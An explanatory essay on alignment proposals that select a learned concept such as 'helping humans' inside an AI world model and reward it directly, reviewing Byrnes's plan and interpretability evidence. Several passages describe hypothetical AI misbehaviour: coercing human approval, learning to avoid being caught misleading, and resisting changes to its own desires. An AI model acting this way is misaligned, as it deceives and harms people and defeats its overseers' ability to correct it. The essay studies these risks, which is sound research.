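# Finding a chosen concept inside a learned world model

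## A proposal to reward a concept the system has already learned

Alignment researchers try to build AI systems with the motivations their designers intended. Much of their work uses reward, where designers score what a system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In a smaller family of proposals, designers first let the system learn about the world by whatever method works best. They then look inside it for the concept they want it to care about, and attach a strong positive value directly to that concept.

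Suppose the concept is "helping humans". A system that has learned from enough human language and behaviour will have some internal representation of it, in the form of a pattern among a great many unlabelled numbers. Somebody has to find that pattern and establish that it represents helping humans rather than something that often accompanies it, such as people saying thank you.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, made one such proposal in 2023. It is meant for a hypothetical kind of AI and makes sense only given his view of how that AI would work.

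### Byrnes's picture of a brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do whatever people can do with their intelligence, including long projects such as founding a company and running it for years. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AGI that learns and decides using algorithms similar to the human brain's. He expects that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the learning algorithm of the cortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, and asks what those people should then do to keep the resulting AI safe.

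Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's division of the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem starts with random internal settings, much like an untrained neural network, and learns from experience during the animal's life. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape this learning.

A brain-like AGI learns a world model, the part of the system that predicts and represents the world. Entries for concepts such as "dog" or "honesty" form without labels as the system learns, and no programmer writes them. Programmers could read the network's activation, the list of numbers describing its internal state at one moment, but they could not tell from that list alone what the system was thinking about.

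A separate part of the system judges the thoughts that the world model produces, which can be memories, images or plans. Byrnes uses the psychological term "valence" for how good or bad a thought seems to the system. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, usually call this "value" and call the component that estimates it the "critic". On this account, the system decides what to do by thinking a thought, having the critic assign it a valence, and then either acting on it or moving on to another.

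*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two learning processes that run side by side throughout life. One updates beliefs. For example, a person who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala learns a fact but still wants the same things as before. The other updates desires from reward, as when someone tries a new activity, finds it very pleasant and wants to do it again. Because the two processes are separate, the programmers could change what the system wants without changing what it knows.

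### The 2023 plan

Byrnes introduces the plan with a story. Someone hears the person they admire most say that the moon is wonderful, and the remark affects them so strongly that the moon seems wonderful to them from then on. They look at it more often. They might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer when NASA wants astronauts for a lunar trip, and they would certainly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up.

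Only one thing has changed in this person's head, the valence of the concept "moon", and the rest follows because thoughts have parts. As a rough model, Byrnes treats the valence of a whole thought as a weighted average of the valences of its pieces. For the thought of a moon poster on the bedroom wall:

valence(thought) ≈ w₁ × valence(the moon) + w₂ × valence(poster on a wall) + w₃ × valence(white circle on black)

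The weights depend on what the person is attending to. If the first valence is raised far enough, every thought that includes the moon becomes more attractive. But the villain's plot gets a negative valence because that thought has two steps, in which the moon is first present and then gone, and Byrnes supposes that this kind of loss flips the sign. He is unsure of the details.

People can call the moon good, which is odd because we normally call actions or states of the world good, and the moon is neither. Byrnes thinks the ability to value a bare concept is part of the brain's learning algorithm. The plan depends on a future AGI having the same ability.

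Byrnes's example of a target is "human flourishing". The programmers first train the system as if they cared only about capability, until it has learned the concept. He argues that it will learn the concept because it has to understand what people mean when they say those words. The programmers then have to intervene before the system is able and willing to undermine them. Keeping it isolated, or starting with a phase in which it only watches and predicts, might give them more time to do so.

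Next they look for the activations that go with the concept. Byrnes's quick suggestion is that they let the system watch YouTube and record which neurons become active when a character says "human flourishing". After finding and checking a candidate pattern, they edit the critic to give it an extremely high valence, and perhaps to set the valence of everything else to zero.

If everything except human flourishing had a valence of zero, the system would have to work out each time that charging its battery helps humans flourish. Byrnes doubts that any real agent could function this way. He would rather let the old valences fade gradually while ordinary learning gives new ones to whatever proves useful for flourishing, such as keeping a to-do list. In his 2025 account, he adds a safeguard to keep these useful habits from taking over. The programmers alter the desire-updating process so that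 the implanted desire can never fade and no other desire can grow comparably strong.

Byrnes says he does not know what such a system would then do. It would rate plans by how strongly they activate a concept that is a loose bundle of associations. He called the proposal mediocre from the start and claimed only that he had no strong reason to think it would fail.

Byrnes thinks the target has to be a single unit in the world model that the system can match against concrete situations. He rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, because he could not say himself whether a given scenario matched it. He also decided against "I am being helpful", because evidence about other people's helpfulness may not identify the system's concept of its own helpfulness.

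### The versions of Herd and Wentworth

In 2024 Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, named this family of proposals "goals selected from learned knowledge". In his retelling of Byrnes's plan, the programmers tell the agent to think about human flourishing instead of waiting for the words to come up in a video. They then record the resulting state and strongly connect it to whatever the critic uses to represent "good". Causing a system to think of a concept in order to record it is called evoking.

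Herd compares the task to explaining kindness to an alien. After seeing many scenes of people helping one another, the alien might still learn something close but wrong, such as charity with a faint note of contempt. If one could read the alien's mind, one could wait for it to think of kindness and signal "that one". It would be better still if the alien knew some English. Herd also includes a simpler case in the same family, in which designers write the goal of a language-model agent as a sentence and the words select the concept without anyone inspecting the network's internals.

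John Wentworth had proposed something similar for neural networks in general two years earlier. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) objects that other alignment schemes tend to be complicated and to assume excellent interpretability tools, which show what the internal parts of a network do. He argues that with tools that good, the complicated scheme is unnecessary. Designers could find the system's internal concept for the thing they want it to aim at, find the internal process that searches for ways to reach goals, and rewire that search to aim at the concept. He calls this retargeting the search.

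Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which here implies that the system's concepts will resemble human ones closely enough to be usable. The second is that a capable system contains a general-purpose search that can be given a new goal. Critics who replied to his post mostly disputed the second. One cited Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves but owes much of its strength to shortcuts that are useful only for winning. Those shortcuts would be worthless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that a general system also learns general ways of producing shortcuts, and that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal.

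This objection applies less to Byrnes's version. He expects beliefs and desires to sit in two separate learned structures because the programmers will have written the system that way, so they would know where to make the edit. Wentworth expects both to emerge together in a single structure, so he would have to find the search before he could redirect it. But Byrnes's plan still faces much the same problem. It fades valences and regrows them because habits learned for old goals have to be relearned for the new one.

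### Why select a concept when one could train it

Byrnes, Herd and Wentworth all distrust the usual alternative of rewarding good behaviour until the right goal forms. Byrnes's main worry is that the process that updates the system's desires fits them ever more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes. If the reward comes from human approval, a sufficiently capable system can get more of it by forcing people to approve, for example by kidnapping their families, as Byrnes describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*.

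Rewarded examples are also a poor way to specify an idea. A designer who rewards honest answers in practice rewards answers that look honest. Byrnes is fairly sure that a system trained this way would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learned "don't be misleading", because getting caught has an immediate, visible effect on the other person. If the world model already contains a concept of honesty, the designers can skip the examples and reward that concept directly.

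Herd also argues that learning by prediction provides more information than learning from reward. After each guess, a predictive system finds out in full detail what happened, whereas reward is a single number measuring how well things went. He therefore expects concepts learned by prediction to be richer, and to hold up better in new situations, than goals built from reward.

The alignment problem is usually split in two. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be good to pursue, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to have that goal rather than another that also fits the training. The proposal appeals to Wentworth because, he argues, there is no inner problem left if designers can set the goal directly. He says the outer problem remains, and that he would not trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be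 fatal.

The contrast between selecting and training is less sharp than it sounds. On one view, when companies train language models with human feedback, the reward mostly selects behaviour the model had already learned from text. Byrnes now places his plan at one end of a continuum defined by how much reward continues to reshape the system's desires. Selection still carries a different risk from reward. The designers might choose the wrong pattern, with very little afterwards to correct the mistake, whereas the danger with reward is a loophole in the scoring.

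### Pointing at the wrong pattern

Byrnes raised a problem with his own plan. If the programmers pick out the neurons that are active when a character in a video says "human flourishing", they may not know whether those neurons stand for human flourishing, for a person saying those words, or for a person saying those words in a YouTube video.

A toy network whose activation has only three numbers shows how the mistake could happen. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly some pattern is present. In one scene, a nurse helps a patient and the patient thanks her. The network represents this scene with the activation (4, 4, 1), so the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4. An empty car park gives the activation (0, 0, 3) and scores 0. On these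 two scenes, the direction looks like a good detector for helping. The next table compares it with two other directions on the same scenes and two more. All the numbers are invented.

| Scene | Activation | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse helps a patient, who thanks her | (4, 4, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| An empty car park | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger secretly pays off a family's debt | (4, 0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
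| A man accepts thanks for work he did not do | (0, 4, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In this network the first number rises with help and the second with thanks, though the programmers can't tell this from the numbers alone. The three directions agree perfectly on the first two scenes and differ only when help and thanks don't occur together. Being thanked is a correlate of helping, meaning that it is distinct from helping but usually accompanies it. Programmers who had recorded only the nurse and the car park could attach a high valence to (0, 1, 0) and produce a system that is drawn to gratitude, whether or not anyone has been helped.

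The system would have little reason to correct the error. Byrnes argues that a moon-lover would not try to become convinced that the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling, because they would judge that plan by their current values, and they currently care about the real moon. By the same reasoning, a system that mistakenly values being thanked would judge a proposal to make it value helping by how much thanks would follow. Byrnes expects capable systems with long-term goals to resist changes to their own desires as a strong default, although he points out that people often welcome such changes.

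He concedes that the plan could fail in this way, and says he would want extra work on any candidate before anyone edited the critic, such as studying when its neurons are active and what they connect to. He does not say how much of this work would be enough. He also worries that the system must come to treat the real world as real and videos as mere videos, which may take some training in a robot body. Elsewhere he warns against relying on interpretability in general, partly because a world model has millions of entries. The 2023 plan needs only one of them, but another of his warnings still applies, that a system which keeps learning will keep changing the entry after the programmers have inspected it.

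### Byrnes's later verdict

That last point is a large part of why Byrnes has since turned against the plan. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, he wrote that it has severe issues, "which might or might not be solvable at all". He said the same of his other main approach, giving an AGI a reward function modelled on human social instincts. He most disliked how badly implanting a desire fits with a system that keeps learning and meeting new kinds of situations. He was also uneasy that no agent with such a motivation system has ever existed.

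*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that concepts such as helpfulness are bundles of associations, which shift as the system learns. Eventually the system will consider an action that fits some of these associations well and others badly. A person in that position consults their own feelings about right and wrong, but an AGI without human social instincts would have only the associations. Byrnes suspects that human readers' feelings make the plan look safer to them than it is, because they treat "human flourishing" as partly a synonym for "good", so the concept seems to apply sensibly to any new case.

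By 2026, Byrnes was "much more pessimistic" about this approach than about the one based on social instincts, as he wrote in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. But the problem of finding a concept also arises there. An AGI with something like human sympathy needs concepts for human emotions that its reward function can refer to. Of the options he sees, Byrnes leans towards letting the system learn these concepts by watching people, then having programmers find and label them. He has not worked out how to keep the labels accurate. If the system's reactions keep updating on new labelled data, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If the updating stops, the concepts drift away from the labels.

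### Evidence from other systems

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so nobody can try any part of this proposal on the kind of system Byrnes has in mind. But researchers can study whether people can find a chosen concept in language models, image models and human brains.

Language models are the most convenient of these. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read every activation, ask the model to think about something, and change its internal state to see what happens. Byrnes would object to relying on them too heavily. In *My AGI safety research* he argues that, for alignment, brain-like AGI has somewhat more in common with the reward-trained programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with language models. His objection applies most strongly to conclusions about what goals a system will have. But the search for a concept takes place in the world model, and language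 models also form their internal representations largely by learning to predict. Even if a language model's good behavior doesn't carry over to brain-like AGI, a method for locating "helping humans" inside it plausibly could.

Human brains run the algorithm that a brain-like AGI would resemble, but scanners give only a blurred view of them, and experimenters can't rewrite the valence a person assigns to the moon. Image models let researchers test a visual concept on as many pictures as they like, though "helping" is harder to show in a picture than "striped". Success in any of these systems is weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI than failure in a language model would be. If a method can't find a concept in a language model, where researchers can inspect every number, it is unlikely to work in a system that keeps rewriting its own concepts.

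## What it means for a world model to contain a concept

Byrnes's plan depends on the system having learned a concept of helping humans before anyone looks for it. "The concept" can refer to what people mean by the words, to a pattern inside the network, or to the set of cases in which that pattern becomes active. Programmers can easily know one of these without knowing the others. They can write down every weight in a direction without knowing what it stands for. They can also see a pattern respond correctly to a nurse and an empty car park, as all three directions did in the toy network, without knowing how it will respond to a secret gift.

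The programmers start with a human concept, such as helping, but they edit the valence of a pattern in the world model. They therefore need a way to distinguish patterns that represent helping from patterns that only correlate with it.

### When a pattern represents something

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding borrows a stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science. On this view, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can get the property wrong.

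Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. For a property Z and activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before looking at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose Z is whether a scene shows someone helping, and half the scenes in a collection do. H(Z) is then one bit. If the activations always show whether someone is helping, they carry the whole bit. If they only support a guess that is right nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the activations carry about 0.53. In practice, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, and test it on new examples. A successful probe puts a lower bound on the information the activations carry about that property.

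That is a weak requirement, since nearly everything correlates with something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses the information about ink to find their way. Likewise, a probe might find information about helping that the rest of the network never uses. If programmers attached a high valence to it, the system would favour plans that happened to produce this by-product, regardless of what it used to represent help.

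It matters that a representation can be wrong, because people explain a system's failures by what it misrepresents. Harding imagines BERT, an older language model, wrongly rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation requires a pattern that represents "verb" but can also be active for a noun. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that representation in that sense could never be mistaken.

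Correlation alone doesn't determine when a representation is mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a puzzle of Jerry Fodor's to neural networks. Suppose a horse in bad light triggers the brain state that dogs usually trigger. The state could mean "dog" and be mistaken, or it could mean "dog, or horse in bad light" and be correct, and the second reading fits the correlations better. Similarly, a pattern in a world model might respond both to a nurse helping someone and to a man accepting thanks he doesn't deserve. It may represent "helping" and be wrong about the man, or it may represent "helping or being thanked" and be right in both cases.

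One family of theories holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. These theories originally derived that function from evolution. Neural networks have no evolutionary history, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning to supply the function too. For a network that learned by prediction, we can then ask which interpretation of a pattern explains the network's successful predictions. Suppose the pattern becomes active for the man who received undeserved thanks. If the network then wrongly predicts that he can explain how he did the work, it is reasonable to conclude that the pattern represents helping and was active by mistake. If the pattern mainly supports correct predictions about who will receive praise, it is more plausible that it represents being thanked.

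Yetman thinks it is too strict to require that a representation lead to successful behaviour. Someone who lines up the compass on a map of Toronto backwards will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour, good or bad, and play a part in the mechanism behind it.

This disagreement matters in practice for Byrnes's plan, because editing the critic gives an old pattern a new use. On the function-based view, what a pattern represents depends partly on which parts of the system use it. A pattern that worked well enough for predicting conversations might be only as accurate as that task required. Nothing would correct the pattern for its new use as a goal, though ordinary learning would continue to correct it as a predictor.

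### The argument that the concept is already there

The case for expecting to find the target runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that predicts human speech and behaviour well must model what people mean.
2. It stores that meaning in a form that programmers can separate from everything else it knows.
3. The stored form matches the human concept closely enough to serve as a goal.

The first claim is Byrnes's reason for expecting the system to learn the concept of human flourishing. It was easier to doubt when *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) argued that language systems did many useful things without representing word meaning as people do. Language models have improved enormously since, which removes doubts about what they can do, but they might still do it by different means than people. Yetman rejects the most extreme form of the doubt, that language models are elaborate look-up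 tables of memorised text, and argues that at least some of their behaviour depends on real representations.

I expect this part of the argument to hold for a capable brain-like AGI, which would have to deal with people as well as predict their sentences.

A system that predicts speech has to track several concepts related to helping: what helps, what people call help, and what looks like help to a bystander. These differ because people say "happy to help" just before refusing, and a suspect may be described as "helping the police with their enquiries". The better the system models people, the more of these related concepts it will contain, though the programmers want only one of them.

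### Neurons and directions

Whether a chosen concept can be separated from others depends on how the network stores it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) sets out three views. A network might give each concept its own neurons. It might store each concept as a direction across many neurons, with each neuron serving many concepts. Or it might use a code that no weighted sum can read. As an example of the third, suppose a toy network marks helping by giving two numbers the same sign. Then (3, 3) and (−3, −3) mean help, while (3, −3) and (−3, 3) mean no help, and no weighted sum separates the two groups. A critic that works by weighted averages, as in Byrnes's rough model, could not attach a valence to that concept.

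The idea that concepts overlap across many neurons goes back to the 1980s. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a small example, a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The natural method is to judge each pair and then compare the answers. Researchers could not match these steps to separate sets of neurons. They found a match only after describing the activations in different coordinates, which amounts to looking for directions in activation space.

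*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that high-level concepts often behave approximately like directions. Its theory covers a simple case with two shapes and two colours. Shape is stored cleanly if the step from square to circle is the same for both colours, because a detector that learned shape on one colour then works on the other. The paper also reports that this kind of storage improves along the macaque's visual pathway, which is some evidence that brains use it too. It proves that the non-linear operations in a network weaken such storage.

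A network can also hold more concepts than it has numbers by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference between concepts. If the directions for "helping" and "invoice" overlap by 0.1, a thought with an invoice at strength 10 and no help in it still scores 1 for helping. That hardly matters for a prediction, but an extremely high valence would magnify it. For several years, the dominant view in interpretability was that superposition is why single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still started from this view in August 2026.

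Two months later, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata had helped establish the older view, whose most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's new audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

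Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the evangelist John. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

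The John neuron is a tidy example, but it adds a name that two very different things share. A neuron that added "help" for a rescue, a help desk and a "help wanted" sign would pass the same test, and it would make a terrible goal.

Even if most neurons have one job, a concept can still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's specialised neurons and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 models. The share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell as models grew,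 from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if all those neurons are readable, someone still has to work out which of them together represent "helping humans".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used hand-picked neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine weak evidence from the whole activation. The same kind of neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So a few neurons may be enough to push a model towards a concept even if they don't represent all of it.

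The two camps may be partly describing different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the shared channel that carries information between a language model's layers, but not in the neurons that read from the channel and write to it. If so, programmers would do better to look for a concept as a direction in the channel and as a group of neurons among those that read from and write to it.

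None of this determines how a brain-like AGI would store anything. Cammarata found that changing an image model's design, but not its size or training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost zero to 99–100%. If interpretability depends that much on design, people building a brain-like AGI might be able to choose an interpretable design, provided they cared about it early enough.

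### Natural abstractions

Even if a world model stores a concept cleanly, that concept might not match a human one. The main reason to expect a match is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Many parts of the world carry overlapping information about one another, and a compact summary of the overlap is useful for prediction. Wentworth's example is daytime. You can use a light reading outside the house to roughly estimate the reading outside the office or in many other places. "Daytime" summarizes what these readings have in common, so any system that predicts light levels would benefit from learning the concept, even if it never learns the word.

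*Natural Latents* (2025) turns this into two conditions. Call the two light readings X₁ and X₂ and the summary Λ. First, the summary has to account for the connection between the readings, so that once you know it, one reading says nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The summary also has to be recoverable from either reading alone. If two agents make the same predictions and one of them uses a summary that meets both conditions, that summary is guaranteed to have a translation into the other's concepts. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. For example, a cloud over the office breaks the pattern a little. The paper also gives reasons to expect learning systems to find such summaries. A system with limited capacity needs the smallest summary that connects its observations, and a system that can't rely on any single observation needs a summary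 it can recover from many of them.

Helping is a harder case than daytime. The evidence for it includes what the helper does, how the other person's life changes and what that person says. When a stranger secretly pays off a family's debt, the help shows in the family's bank balance but not in anything they say to the stranger. When a doctor gives a useless pill to a grateful patient, the patient's words suggest help, but their health shows none. Helping therefore can't be recovered from each piece of evidence alone, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover it as it stands. A better choice of evidence might fix this. Even then, the paper concedes that the agents would still have to work out which words go with which summaries, which is the same problem the programmers had.

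Byrnes was sceptical at first because he thought the approach was about objects with positions in space, and honesty and solar cell efficiency are hard to describe that way. Wentworth replied that a natural abstraction need not have a location, and gave daytime as an example. They then disagreed about concepts that humans don't yet have. Wentworth compared these to snow for someone who grew up in a desert, who would find it unfamiliar but easy enough to grasp on seeing it. Byrnes imagined hearing for the first time about "ems", human minds running on computers, and having to decide whether to care about them. He would try analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts made him feel concern. A shared concept of an em would not settle whether helping one counts as helping a human.

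Researchers have looked for shared concepts by comparing networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) is that networks converge on a common model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) checked how much of the apparent convergence was an artefact. They gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and compared 204 pairs of models.

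Some measures compare the overall arrangement of activations in two models. Wide networks can score high on these measures by chance when there are few examples, and depth inflates the scores further because researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. Correcting for chance reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second kind of measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Only about 1% (10 in 1,023) would match by chance here, and the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after correction.

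More capable models increasingly share an ordering of which things are closer together, but not the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks forms of agreement from weak to strong and places neighbour overlap near the bottom, well below the convergence proposed in the Platonic hypothesis. When a concept is used as a goal, its boundary matters most. Two systems can both place a nurse near a paramedic even though only one classifies flattery as help. Landau and Keren also argue that matching structure doesn't establish what the structure represents, since two networks could share a pattern for "helping or being thanked" rather than for helping alone. The models in these comparisons also learned from text and images that people had produced, so their similarity is only indirect evidence about a system that learns mostly from its own experience.

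### Whether "helping humans" is one concept

People use "helping" to mean assisting, obeying or pleasing someone, which usually go together. A nurse who brings a patient the water she asked for does all three. If a man who is trying to quit smoking orders someone to fetch cigarettes, the person who fetches them obeys him without assisting him. Praising a terrible singer pleases him without assisting or obeying him. A world model might have one pattern that covers all three, or a separate pattern for each. It might also have no stored pattern for "helping humans", and instead combine its patterns for "helping" and "humans" whenever the concept comes up.

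That last arrangement would not suit Byrnes, whose plan needs a single unit, or atomic concept. A reader suggested a different target to him: increasing the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. The reader thought this was simpler than "human flourishing" because it might be possible to define it mathematically. Byrnes liked the idea but saw it as a complicated thought in several steps. A target that is simple to define may still be hard to find in a network, and he expects it to be harder to find when it takes a longer sentence to describe and has fewer vivid examples.

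His model of valence shows the problem with building a concept from parts. Suppose the programmers find no unit for "helping humans", so they give "helping" and "humans" a valence of 10 each and leave everything else at zero. With equal weights, the thought of helping humans gets 10, and robbing humans gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, the same as helping bees. A weighted average also gives a dog helping a man the same valence as a man helping a dog, because the parts are identical. A real critic might respond to how the parts fit together, but the programmers would then have to find that arrangement too.

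If assisting, obeying and pleasing have separate patterns, the programmers could in principle pick only assisting. They would have less choice if these were branches of a single pattern. Cammarata describes neurons that develop such branches during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Such an offshoot is harmless and often useful in a predictor. But a system that valued what the Colorado neuron responds to would also place some value on tornadoes, and one that valued what a "helping" neuron responds to might also value obedience.

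The number of patterns may also change with the size of the network. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, which larger versions split among separate neurons for specific cars. If helping divides in the same way, a larger world model could have separate units for teaching, lending and rescuing. If programmers found only the unit for rescuing, the system they built would favor situations where people are in danger and get rescued.

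## Asking a model to think of examples

Programmers could get the system to think about "helping humans" in several ways while they record. The system could read or watch something that involves the concept, such as the YouTube videos Byrnes suggests. It could produce its own examples, such as stories about people helping one another. Or the programmers could tell it to hold the concept in mind, as in Herd's version of the plan.

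When the system reads examples, the recording includes the programmers' idea of helping, because they chose the examples, along with everything else on the page. A system that writes its own stories draws on its own idea of helping, but the recording also includes its processing of characters, sentences and the request. If the system is asked to hold the concept in mind instead, there are no examples, and so no outward sign that it followed the instruction.

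### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues tried an early form of evoking, which they named representation engineering. They had a model read short texts, asked it to consider how much of a concept each text contained, and compared the activations to find a direction for that concept. Their concepts included several emotions. They also found that steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations, could change how often the model refused requests.

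In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, write the examples itself. They note that the same method could extract many other kinds of concept.

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of word and topic, or 205,200 in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to show the emotion through what the characters did, said, thought and physically felt. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced carries his games console to a pawn shop.

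The researchers then recorded Claude's activations on the finished stories, so the study combines producing examples with reading them. They seem to have left out the request that prompted each story. They got very similar results when they presented the stories as answers to a user.

For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion might not be apparent in the opening words. They then averaged over all the stories for one emotion, which gives m(e), and subtracted m̄, the average across all the emotions:

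v(e) = m(e) − m̄

This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the effects of topics such as fences and delayed flights largely cancel out as well. The result is a direction for each emotion, which the researchers call an emotion vector.

Some of these vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers had Claude write dialogues with no emotional content at all, not even pleasantries. Activations vary on such text too, for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers found the principal components of this variation, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and took enough of them (p₁, p₂ and so on) to explain half of it. They then removed those components from each emotion vector:

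v′(e) = v(e) − Σₖ (v(e) · pₖ) pₖ

The cleaned vectors fluctuated less from one token to the next. The main findings also held without this step.

The toy network from earlier, with its three-number activations, shows what the two subtractions do. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3, 2) for stories about helping and (1, 1, 1) for stories about a wide range of concepts. The difference is (3, 2, 1). If neutral text varies only in the third number, the cleaning step sets that number to zero and leaves (3, 2, 0). In this network the first number rises with help and the second with thanks, so the finished direction still contains a good deal of thanks. The man who accepts thanks for work he did not do has the activation (0, 4, 2) and scores 8, while the stranger who secretly pays off a debt has the activation (4, 0, 1) and scores 12. The subtractions remove what helping stories share with other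 text, but they can't remove thanks because it is more common in stories about helping.

### What the vectors respond to

A direction computed from a set of stories will probably separate those stories, whatever it represents. So Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude over a large collection of unrelated documents and chat logs and looked at the passages where each vector was most active. These passages illustrated the corresponding emotions. The vectors also made related words more likely in the model's output, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector.

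The check on unrelated documents is useful because another of the team's methods failed it. The team had trained a classifier to detect what a speaker was feeling, even when the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content. The researchers suspected it had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

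They also wrote twelve user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, including one about a daughter's first steps and one about an eviction notice. Each vector was generally most active for the message written to suggest its emotion. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve, even the one in which someone was breaking into the user's flat. The team took these measurements just before Claude's reply, and they think this vector reflects the sympathetic answer it was about to give. A "helping" vector would have the same problem, since an assistant is about to help in almost every conversation. A later section discusses the difference between the model's own helping and other people's.

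The vectors might still have been responding to particular words. To test this, the researchers used prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user who has taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain says the pain is gone, feels great and asks for help getting more. When the dose went from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers of the network. The early layers showed no clear difference, presumably because they had not yet combined the number with the rest of the message. The user expresses no fear at either dose, so the vector seems to respond to what the dose means.

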